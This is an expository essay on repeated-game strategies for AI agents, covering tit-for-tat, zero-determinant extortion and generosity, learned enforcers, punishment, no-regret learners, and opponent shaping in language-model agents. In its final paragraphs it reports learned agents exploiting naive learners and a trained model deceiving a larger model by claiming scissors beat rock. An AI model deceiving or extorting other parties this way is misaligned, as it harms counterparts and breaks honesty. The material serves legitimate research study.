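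The folk theorem allows too many outcomes. Mutual defection in every round is still an equilibrium. If both players are patient and any departure leads to permanent defection, so is an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4 respectively. Hao and Leung (2014), in *Introducing Decision Entrustment Mechanism into Repeated Bilateral Agent Interactions*, propose aiming for the equilibrium outcome with the highest total payoff, which here is mutual cooperation.

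A leader with a fixed policy has an easier task than two players looking for an equilibrium, because only the counterpart's incentives matter. But threatening to defect forever is a poor policy, since a single mistake or misread message would lower each player's payoff by 2 in every later round.

### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving policy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026), Axelrod found that successful strategies were never the first to defect, retaliated, forgave opponents who returned to cooperation, and were easy to understand.

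Tit-for-tat also keeps the two players' total payoffs close together. When the counterpart first defects, it gets 5 and the leader gets 0, so the counterpart is 5 ahead. If it keeps defecting, both get 1 per round, so the gap stays at 5. When it cooperates again, the leader is still copying the last defection, so the leader gets 5, the counterpart gets 0, and the gap closes. The counterpart is therefore always either level or exactly 5 ahead. Over 1,000 rounds, the average payoffs differ by at most 0.005. The counterpart can do much better only by raising the leader's payoff too.

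The counterpart's best response to tit-for-tat depends on how patient the counterpart is. Tit-for-tat copies the counterpart's last move, so the counterpart faces only two situations, one in which the leader is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. That leaves three responses to compare.

| Response to tit-for-tat | Counterpart's average | At *δ* = 0.5 | At *δ* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
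| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5/(1 + *δ*) | 3.33 | 2.63 |
| Always defect | 5 − 4*δ* | 3 | 1.4 |

Steady cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat when 3 is more than 5/(1 + *δ*). This holds when *δ* is above 2/3, or equivalently when the players expect to meet more than three times. The threat of permanent defection only required *δ* to be above 1/2. Tit-for-tat needs a more patient counterpart because it punishes a defection for only one round.

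Tit-for-tat is vulnerable to mistakes. If two agents both play it and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 per round instead of 3. Further accidents can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, the agents spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average only 2.25, even if accidents are very rare.

The leader can fix this by forgiving some defections at random. If it cooperates after a defection with probability *f*, a very patient counterpart that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets (5 + 3*f*)/2 per round on average, so steady cooperation remains its best response as long as *f* is below 1/3. At *f* = 0.2, alternating loses the counterpart 0.2 per round, and two agents that both use this policy take about five rounds to recover from an accidental defection.

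Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, entered 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of setting. This is a reason not to treat tit-for-tat as the answer to every repeated game. However, a benevolent leader needs its counterparts to find that cooperating benefits them, and it doesn't have to outscore other strategies in a tournament to achieve that.

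### Fairness and extortion from the same algebra

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that tit-for-tat belongs to a large family of strategies that each enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They call these zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that equals zero in their proof. We call any policy that enforces such a relation an enforcer.

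A simple version of the argument goes as follows. The leader's policy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After each round, take the probability that the leader will cooperate next and subtract 1 if it has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. This is the expected change in the leader's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, since the leader can't keep cooperating more and more. Now choose the four probabilities so that, after every outcome, the change equals

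*α* × (leader's payoff) + *β* × (counterpart's payoff) + *γ*.

Then this sum must also average zero, which gives a linear relation between the average payoffs. The counterpart can influence how often each outcome occurs but can't change this relation. Earlier proofs assumed that the averages converge. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) drops this assumption and shows that enforcers control payoffs more tightly than those proofs implied.

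Here are four enforcers for the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. In the second column, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with the leader's move first. The last two columns give long-run average payoffs, with the leader's first.

| Policy | Probability of cooperating after CC, CD, DC, DD | Relation enforced | Counterpart always defects | Counterpart always cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
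| Equaliser | 2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3 | Counterpart gets 2 | 0.75, 2 | 3.67, 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Equal payoffs | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Extortionate | 7/9, 0, 2/3, 0 | Leader's gain above 1 is twice the counterpart's | 1, 1 | 3.5, 2.25 |
| Generous | 1, 1/8, 1, 1/4 | Leader's shortfall below 3 is twice the counterpart's | 0.78, 1.89 | 3, 3 |

The equaliser is nearly useless to a designer, though it looks powerful. The counterpart gets 2 whatever it does, so every response is a best response and the margin is zero. The leader's own payoff then depends on what the counterpart does, and the counterpart has no reason to prefer one response over another.

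The other three policies all make steady cooperation the counterpart's best response, but they divide the gains differently. Against the extortionate policy, the counterpart can raise its average payoff from 1 to 2.25 by cooperating, and the leader gains two units for each unit the counterpart gains. Against the generous policy, the counterpart can reach 3 by cooperating, and when it falls short of 3, the leader falls short by twice as much.

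A single formula covers all three:

*κ* − (leader's average) = *χ* × (*κ* − counterpart's average).

With *χ* = 1 the payoffs are equal. With *χ* = 2, setting *κ* to 1 gives the extortionate policy and setting it to 3 gives the generous one. A designer, or someone who tampers with the agent, can therefore turn the generous policy into the extortionate one by changing only *κ*. This lowers the sum of payoffs only from 6 to 5.75 but lowers the smaller payoff from 3 to 2.25, so the smaller payoff is the better of these two criteria for detecting extortion.

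Extortion also fails against itself. If both agents use the extortionate policy, the two relations can both hold only if each agent averages 1, so they end up defecting, whereas two generous agents average 3 each. This matches the earlier finding that greedy leaders do badly against each other.

The evidence from human counterparts is less reassuring. *Autocratic strategies for alternating games* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2016) summarises experiments in which extortion usually earned less than generosity when a person used it, but could earn more when a computer did. The computer result comes from *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), which found that extortion worked better when people knew what kind of opponent they faced and had long enough to adapt. Some participants still never became more cooperative, either because they didn't see that cooperating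 would earn them more or because they refused to give in. Extortion might therefore be profitable for a company whose customers know they are dealing with software and deal with it often.

### Training an agent to align incentives

Press and Dyson's algebra requires a game that is small enough to write down and stays the same in every round. McAvoy and colleagues allow the game to change between rounds and replace the algebra with a learning procedure. They look for a policy to which the counterpart's best response produces the leader's target payoffs. They also ask how the leader can find a policy under which every change that raises the counterpart's payoff moves both players closer to the target.

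The second demand is stricter, and one of their examples shows why it can matter. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, −2, 5 and 0, a leader plays "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating its last move after a good payoff and switching after a bad one. A selfish counterpart that improves its policy step by step eventually learns to cooperate, but this can take a long time, and the leader's payoff may drop meanwhile. If the leader plays tit-for-tat instead, the counterpart learns quickly and both payoffs rise together. The leader should therefore prefer tit-for-tat if the relationship might end before the counterpart finishes adapting.

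Enforcers answer the second question when the target lies at the top of the line they enforce. The difficulty is that a relation between long-run payoffs seems to require looking at the whole game at once. McAvoy and colleagues turn it into a condition on two consecutive rounds. Let *Φ* be the weighted sum that the leader wants to average zero, such as the leader's payoff minus the counterpart's. The leader can enforce this if there is a function *ψ* of its own move such that, after every pair of moves,

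*Φ* = *ψ*(current move) − *δ* × *ψ*(next move) − (1 − *δ*) × *ψ*(first move),

where the last two terms are averages if the leader randomises. When we add up the rounds with their discount weights, each *ψ* term cancels against one from the next round, and the total is zero.

Tit-for-tat shows how the cancellation works. When *δ* is 1, the last term vanishes, and we can set *ψ* to 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the leader cooperates and the counterpart defects, the leader falls behind by 5. It defects next, so the right-hand side is 0 − 5 = −5, which matches that deficit. So *ψ* carries an imbalance into the next round, where the leader's move can correct it.

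In a game whose state changes, such as a market where stock levels vary, the leader may be unable to correct an imbalance in the next round. McAvoy and colleagues therefore let *ψ* depend on the state as well as the move, so that it can carry the imbalance through several rounds until the leader can correct it.

The learning algorithm trains two randomly initialized neural networks, one for the leader's policy and one for *ψ*, to satisfy the condition. After each pair of consecutive rounds, it measures the gap between the two sides of the equation and adjusts both networks to reduce it. The algorithm doesn't optimize the leader's payoff or require knowledge of the counterpart's policy.

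In the first test, the leader tried to enforce equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. It played 100 opponents in succession, for an average of 100 rounds each. Each opponent reacted to the previous round with randomly chosen probabilities. The opponents did not learn and served only to give the leader experience.

Before training, the payoff pairs that an opponent could reach against the leader filled a two-dimensional region, and a selfish opponent could exploit the leader. After training, the region shrank almost to the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The leader had in effect learned tit-for-tat without being told to reciprocate. McAvoy and colleagues also prove that opponents with longer memories can't reach any payoffs outside the region reachable with one round of memory, which matters because nobody could test every long-memory opponent.

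The method gave a similar result in a game with two states. A red player and a blue player see coins that alternate between the two colours. A player gains 1 by taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Each state favours one player, but averaged over both states the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The trained leader again brought the payoffs close to a line on which the counterpart does best by leaving the leader's coins alone.

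In the next game, a player can do nothing, give up 1 so that the other player gains 3 (mild cooperation), or give up 2.5 so that the other player gains 4 (full cooperation). Each player gets 2 if both cooperate mildly, but only 1.5 if both cooperate fully. A leader trained to enforce equal payoffs got selfish counterparts to cooperate mildly, which is the efficient outcome, even though no one had specified which level of cooperation was best.

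McAvoy and colleagues then gave the leader the generous target of falling short of 2 by twice as much as the counterpart. No policy can enforce this. A counterpart that always cooperates fully gets at most 1.5, so the leader should get at most 1. But the leader gets 1.5 even if it gives away as much as it can by also cooperating fully. Training couldn't meet the target, and the attainable payoffs still formed a two-dimensional region. Even so, the counterpart's best response to the trained policy was mild cooperation, which gives both players 2.

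This is useful for design because an agent can fail at its training objective and still create the right incentives, though it loses control over the payoffs along the way. An agent that enforces equal payoffs keeps either player from being far ahead whenever the game stops, while one that fails at its objective may leave payoffs quite unequal until the counterpart reaches its best response.

In the hardest test, rewards were sparse. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma was followed by several rounds in which neither player's moves affected payoffs. The leader remembered only the previous round, but it could use its moves in these empty rounds to pass along what had happened before the gap, and then reward or punish it. Four different moves are enough to encode four possible outcomes.

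This time, the counterpart was a selfish learner that adjusted its policy towards higher payoffs. Over 100 runs, average payoffs rose slowly for both players. The players soon reached mutual cooperation in some runs but struggled in others. In one failed run that the researchers examined, the leader had already aligned the incentives, but the selfish learner hadn't found the best response. Whether a leader can also shape how its counterpart learns is a separate problem.

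The theory behind these results covers only two agents, and the study considers only games in which the players could swap roles without changing anything, because equal payoffs are a doubtful measure of fairness in other games. The games are also tiny compared with an interaction like a supply contract. The algorithm uses the counterpart's reward in every round, so the leader has to observe it or estimate it reliably. A supplier who overstates its costs would look poorer than it is, and a leader that enforces equal payoffs would try to make up the difference.

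### What a leader can enforce, and for how long

*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) shows exactly which relations a leader can enforce in a repeated game. Whatever the counterpart does, the leader needs one way of playing that keeps *Φ* at or above zero and another that keeps it at or below zero. It can then correct an imbalance in either direction by shifting between the two. Defecting and cooperating are enough to enforce equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting never leaves the leader behind in that round and cooperating never puts it ahead.

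The same test shows that the leader can fix the counterpart's average payoff anywhere between 1 and 3, but can't fix its own. By cooperating, the leader guarantees the counterpart at least 3, and by defecting it holds the counterpart to at most 1. The leader can't guarantee itself more than 1.

A longer memory doesn't let the leader enforce more relations. Dimou and McAvoy prove that if any policy can enforce a relation, so can one that switches between two fixed ways of playing, based only on the counterpart's last move and the probabilities the leader used in the last round. A computer can check whether a relation is enforceable, and find a policy that enforces it, by solving linear programs.

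Patience does matter, because a correction is worth nothing if the game ends first. For the extortionate and generous relations above, with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, Dimou and McAvoy's formula for the lowest possible discount factor simplifies to

1 − 2(*χ* − 1)/(4*χ* + 1).

| *χ* | Lowest discount factor | Average number of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.96 | 27 |
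| 1 (equal payoffs) | 1 | no end |

The formula doesn't contain *κ*, so generosity requires exactly as much patience as extortion. Enforcing a payoff relation closer to equality requires a longer game, and exact equality can't be enforced under any discounting. But with a discount factor of 0.99, tit-for-tat still keeps the average payoffs within 0.05 of each other, which is close enough for almost any purpose.

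When the players differ, equality and efficiency can conflict. In one of Dimou and McAvoy's examples, the leader can give up 1 to give the counterpart 3, while the counterpart can give up 1 to give the leader only 2. Mutual cooperation therefore gives the leader 1 and the counterpart 2. The leader can enforce equal payoffs if the discount factor is at least 0.75. The counterpart's best response is then to cooperate every time, but the leader has to withhold cooperation a quarter of the time to keep the payoffs equal. Each gets 1.25, and the total falls from 3 to 2.5. The leader could enforce the payoff ratio from mutual cooperation only in a game without discounting.

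McAvoy and Hauert prove that enforcers also exist when players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, even if the counterpart goes first or chance decides who moves next. Taking turns is closer to how software agents negotiate, since they usually answer each other's messages.

These policies depend on the counterpart staying. *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) studies a counterpart that can leave after any round. Against tit-for-tat, it can defect in the first round and quit with 5 while the leader has 0, so the leader never gets to correct the imbalance. Kangas proves that in this prisoner's dilemma no policy can hold the players' total payoffs to a fixed relation if the counterpart is free to leave. The leader can only enforce relations that also involve the length of the game, and to do so it must cooperate with the same probability in every round. Such a policy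 gives the counterpart no reason to cooperate, because defecting always earns it more.

Tit-for-tat can still create good incentives in this setting. At a discount factor of 0.9, a counterpart gets 5 in total if it defects and leaves, but 30 if it stays and cooperates. The danger is that some counterparts can take the 5 and move on to another victim. A deposit would help here too, since the totals are equal again if a counterpart that leaves while ahead forfeits 2.5 to the leader. Kangas's theorem doesn't rule out such a deposit, because it assumes that leaving has no payoff of its own.

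Exact control can also fail when a player incurs a penalty for acting against its own values. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) proves that zero-determinant strategies no longer exist once this penalty is added. A player can still enforce one-sided limits, such as keeping the other's average payoff below a chosen level. Such limits are enough for many purposes. For example, a designer who wants to prevent exploitation doesn't need to fix the exact payoffs.

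### The price of punishing

Defection is a convenient punishment because it also raises the leader's own payoff in that round. Other punishments lower the leader's payoff. For example, a self-driving car that blocks the road to punish a rude driver also delays itself. Hao and Leung criticise an earlier strategy, Godfather++, for punishing without regard to its own payoff, which lowers that payoff more than necessary.

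Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, look for the cheapest punishment that is severe enough. They set a cap *θ* on what the counterpart may earn while the leader is punishing it. The leader then chooses its policy *p* to

maximise its own payoff, where the counterpart's response *r* belongs to *BR*(*p*) and *u*(*p*, *r*) ≤ *θ*.

Without the cap, this is the ordinary problem of a selfish leader. With the lowest feasible cap, the leader holds the counterpart to its minimax payoff. For games in which players take turns and each position can arise in only one way, Cooper and colleagues compute the solution with a small change to an existing algorithm. Adding chance events or simultaneous moves makes the problem NP-hard.

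They tested the idea with people in an online driving game. A participant and a simulated self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whoever started closer had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took. For 18 participants, the car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if they drove onto it out of turn. For the other 37, the car was just as cautious until a participant bullied it in this way. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge and blocked the participant for 18 seconds, which kept their earnings for that round to 2 cents. After a round without bullying, it went back to being cautious.

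About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. In the cautious group, the other 16 participants all bullied it more than once. In the group that faced punishment, 14 of 31 stopped after the first time, and most of the rest stopped within a few rounds. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.0016). One participant in the cautious group said that since the other car was "completely submissive", they just did what was best for themselves. Only 32% of that group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the other group.

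The punishment was probably harsher than it needed to be. In the simplified game used to compute the car's policy, a driver earned 12 cents by crossing first and 10 cents by waiting, so bullying earned the driver 2 cents more. Capping the driver's earnings at 2 cents in the next round cost the driver 8 to 10 cents. A cap of 7 cents would have cost 3 to 5 cents, which still outweighs the gain, and both cars would have spent less time on the bridge. A benevolent leader should choose the highest cap that deters bullying with a reasonable margin, and maximise the total payoff, not its own, under that cap.

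The experiment also can't separate the effect of the punishment from the effect of the horn, which the car sounded when someone bullied it and throughout the punishing round. Cooper and colleagues say that without the horn, participants didn't understand why the car was behaving as it did. In the exit survey, participants mostly attributed their decisions to the car's driving, but an experiment with a horn and no punishment would be a better test.

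In Hao and Leung's strategy, the counterpart can let the leader choose both players' moves in each round. If the counterpart accepts, the leader picks the pair of moves with the highest total payoff among those an equilibrium can support. If it declines, the leader uses whichever sufficiently severe punishment is best for itself. This makes the signal unmistakable, because the counterpart knows whether it accepted and therefore which response to expect. In simulations, the strategy earned more than earlier ones, both against copies of itself and against several standard learning algorithms. But it works only if the counterpart is willing to let another party's agent choose its moves, which many companies wouldn't be.

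## Counterparts that learn

The design problem assumes that the counterpart answers policy *p* with a response from *BR*(*p*). Most real counterparts have to find that response by trial and error, and some never do. In one training run that McAvoy and colleagues examined, the leader had made cooperation the best response, but the selfish learner still hadn't found it.

Bad luck alone can cause this. Suppose customers in the quality game learn how good the service is only by buying, and each leaves permanently once it has had more bad orders than good ones. Buying is the best response whenever *g*, the probability of good service, is above one half, but a share (1 − *g*)/*g* of customers will still eventually leave. This share is a quarter at *g* = 0.8 and two thirds at *g* = 0.6. A selfish seller with *g* = 0.501, which is almost optimal against customers who know the policy, loses 99.6%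 of them here, while a seller that always gives good service loses none.

### No-regret learning

A more careful customer would come back and try the seller again from time to time. Game theorists often describe such learners by how well they do, whatever algorithm they use. Write *a*ₜ for the leader's move in round *t* and *r*ₜ for the learner's. The learner's regret after *T* rounds is what its best single action would have earned against the leader's actual moves, minus what the learner did earn:

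regret = max over *r* of Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *r*) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

A no-regret learner is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than *T*, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Many simple algorithms achieve this, often with total regret that grows like √*T*.

No-regret learners make mistakes, but the margin limits how many. Suppose a customer's expected regret over 10,000 orders is at most 100. If buying has a margin of *m*, each refusal adds *m* to the regret, so the customer refuses at most 100/*m* times on average. At *g* = 0.501 this limit is 50,000 refusals, which is more than the number of orders. At *g* = 0.6 it is 500, or 5% of orders. A selfish seller guarding against the worst case does best at *g* = 0.6, where it averages at least 2.3, compared with 2.5 against a customer who responds perfectly. A seller that maximises the sum of payoffs sets *g* = 1 and faces at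 most 100 refusals on average, so the total averages at least 3.97 out of 4.

Let *V* be the leader's payoff from the best policy it could commit to in a single round, with ties broken in the leader's favour. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, against any no-regret learner, the leader can bring its average payoff as close to *V* as it likes if the game lasts long enough. The leader has to keep to its policy, but it needs no contract or announcement, because the learner responds to the leader's past behaviour.

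The proof shifts the policy slightly so that the intended response beats the learner's other actions by a positive margin, which requires that response to be inducible. Deng and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one for which some mixture of the other actions does at least as well whatever the leader does. Customers who never care whether they pay by card or by transfer violate this assumption. The argument doesn't depend on whose payoff *V* measures, so it also works for a leader that maximises the sum of payoffs.

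Conditional policies such as tit-for-tat don't help against a learner of this kind. Regret is calculated with the leader's moves held fixed, so it doesn't count the cooperation that the learner lost by defecting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, each round in which the learner cooperated would have earned it at least 1 more if it had defected, so it ends up defecting in nearly every round, even against tit-for-tat. Reciprocity works only if the counterpart compares whole strategies rather than single moves.

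### Which learners a leader can exploit

Against some no-regret learners, a leader can get more than *V*. Many popular algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues show how a leader can exploit this reliance on old payoffs in the following game, where the leader chooses the row and *ε* is a small positive number.

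| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, *ε* | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader can get at most 0 by committing. It gains when the learner plays Right only if it plays Bottom more than half the time, but then the learner prefers Middle.

Against a mean-based learner, the leader plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner settles on Left in the first half, when Left builds up a small positive total payoff. After the leader switches, Left's total soon falls below Right's, which is still 0. Middle starts the second half far behind and catches up only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for almost the whole second half. The leader earns 2 in each of those rounds and averages about 1 over the whole game.

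The learner has almost no regret, since no single action would have earned it more than about 0 over the whole game. But Middle would have earned it 1 more in nearly every round in which it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner avoids this mistake because, on average, it does about as well as if it had replaced any of its actions with the best alternative every time it used that action.

Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can't average more than *V* against a no-swap-regret learner. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions, like the customer in the quality game, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. A standard construction turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, so a company can protect its own learning agent from this kind of exploitation.

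A leader can get more than *V* without harming the learner. In this game the learner averages about 0 either way, so a leader that maximises the sum of payoffs would use the same strategy. The leader would need to know that the learner is mean-based and roughly how long the game will last.

Long memory also makes it harder to find out what a counterpart wants. The seller who found a customer's threshold in seven trials relied on the customer reacting quickly to each new value of *g*. A mean-based customer who has had 100 good orders in a row will keep buying for about 200 more after *g* drops to 0.25, because buying still has the higher total. Each new test may have to outweigh everything that came before it. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example with *M* actions in which finding the best policy to commit to takes exponentially many rounds in *M* against mean-based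 learners, but only polynomially many against no-swap-regret learners.

With two or more learners, the leader can't always secure *V*. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample with two learners. The leader can still secure the payoff it would get by committing to a strategy if the learners responded with a correlated equilibrium among themselves.

### Opponent shaping

Machine learning researchers approached the same problem by changing how the leader trains. A naive learner improves its policy while treating the other agent as a fixed part of its environment. Two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. Opponent shaping means choosing behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns.

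Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the numbers that define the leader's and the counterpart's policies, and let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be their payoffs. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the rate of change as *θ*₁ varies, and ∇₂ for the same with *θ*₂. A naive counterpart changes its policy by *η*∇₂*U*₂, a step of size *η* in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. A LOLA leader tries to maximise its payoff after that step. To a first approximation, its own update is

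change in *θ*₁ = *ρ*∇₁*U*₁ + *ρη*(∇₂*U*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*U*₂,

where *ρ* is the leader's step size. The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₁∇₂*U*₂ is how a change in the leader's policy alters the counterpart's next step, and ∇₂*U*₁ is how much the leader gains when the counterpart's policy changes.

In the quality game, the extra term can reverse the direction of the seller's update. If the customer buys with probability *b*, the seller's payoff is 1 − *g* + 2*b* and the customer's is 1 + *b*(2*g* − 1). Each unit of *g* directly reduces the seller's payoff by 1, so a naive seller lowers *g*. But each unit of *g* also adds 2 to the customer's incentive to buy, and each unit of *b* adds 2 to the seller's payoff. The LOLA update is therefore *ρ*(4*η* − 1), where *η* is the customer's step size, and the seller raises its quality if *η* is above 1/4.

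A naive seller that maximises the sum of payoffs has a similar problem. It lowers its quality when customers buy less than half the time, because good service is wasted on people who don't buy. If we replace *U*₁ with the sum in LOLA's update, the seller raises its quality even when nobody is buying, as long as *η* is above 1/2.

The early experiments used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The model-free method in the last two rows came five years after LOLA.

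| Leader | Counterpart | Leader's average | Counterpart's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Model-free | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Model-free | Model-free | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA helped the naive learner as well as the leader, and two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. But LOLA looks only one step ahead, and it needs the other agent's parameters or an estimate of them. It also assumes that the other agent is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each LOLA agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt itself. In a version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100, two LOLA agents averaged −86.

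*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the counterpart's learning as a larger game, in which each move is a whole episode of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The leader sees both agents' latest policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode, and its reward is what it earns in that episode. The counterpart then updates its policy. Over the course of 100 such updates, the leader can learn by trial and error how its behavior affects the counterpart, without knowing the counterpart's learning rule.

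The leader used this ability to exploit the naive learner. It played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then kept switching between an extortion-like policy and defection, so the learner always adapted one step too late. The learner averaged −2.14, although it could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with a counterpart that works out its best response to each new policy, the leader's average fell to −0.71, and the leader's policy came close to Press and Dyson's extortion.

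The sum of payoffs is a poor guide here because it favors exploitation. It is −2.65 when the model-free leader exploits a naive learner and −2.82 when LOLA faces one, even though the worse-off player gets a higher payoff in the LOLA case.

Two model-free shapers ended up cooperating, but only when they started training against naive learners and gradually moved on to playing each other.

### Shaping between language models

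*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applies the model-free approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner received the previous round's moves and updated after every episode. The shaper also received a running count of each outcome in the trial, and it updated only at the end of the trial, to maximise its payoff over all five episodes.

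| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 4. The shaper got almost the maximum in every round, while the learner got far less than the 1 it could have secured by defecting. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the learner lost as much as the shaper gained.

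In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together earned each player 4 and hunting hares together earned each 1. Two naive learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs. With a shaper, both players consistently learned to hunt the stag. The players' interests agree in this game, so even a selfish shaper does what a benevolent leader would do. But a leader that hunted the stag every time would also have made the stag the learner's best response, by a margin of 1, so the comparison with two naive learners doesn't show how much of the improvement required shaping.

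The last game is more interesting for design because the learner could still gain by exploiting a shaper that always cooperated. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its other rewards alone. They also considered rewarding it with the sum of both payoffs, but then the shaper does better by cooperating whatever the learner does, so it has no reason to punish defection, and in equilibrium it cooperates while the learner defects. With the higher reward for mutual cooperation, the shaper prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. This works like the delegation remedy for the Samaritan's dilemma.

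The shapers didn't succeed only because they had extra information. A naive learner that received counts of earlier outcomes in the same episode did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies, and its result in Chicken depended on how its opponent played at the start. The shaping was also fairly robust to wording. When the prompt presented the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma as a table, the shaper still averaged 3.50 and the learner 0.53. But these results come from one small model that chose between two fixed words and couldn't negotiate, and the researchers tuned the shaper's training settings for each game.

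### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted a much cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more a player earns from it than it would expect on average in that situation. Write *A*ₜ for the leader's advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ for the counterpart's. Standard reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to *A*ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces *A*ₜ with

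*A*ₜ + *βδ* × (Σ *δ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*ₖ) × *B*ₜ,

where the sum runs over earlier rounds *k*, *δ* is the discount factor and *β* sets the strength of the new term. If the leader has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, and training strengthens actions that also benefit the counterpart. If it has been doing badly, training strengthens actions that hurt the counterpart.

Suppose *β* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, and cooperating now costs the leader 1 and gives the counterpart 2. If the leader's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the formula gives −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 2.24, so cooperation becomes more likely. If it was −2, the result is −4.24, so cooperation becomes less likely. The leader learns a kind of reciprocity, although nobody programmed it to.

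Piche and colleagues first showed that standard reinforcement learning makes language models greedy, with every model family they tried and in all three of their games. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide coins worth 10 each to one of them and 1 each to the other. Each agent has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine who values the coins more. Each agent sends a message and then proposes how many coins it should get. The best joint strategy is to be honest about the hands and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

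| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards | Trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

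Agents trained on the sum of rewards do best among themselves, but a greedy agent takes most of the reward they could have had. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the joint payoff but are much better protected against greedy agents. They also take more than their share from an agent that always cooperates, so they aren't benevolent.

How new counterparts learn to respond matters more to a designer. When Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate. A similar agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted.

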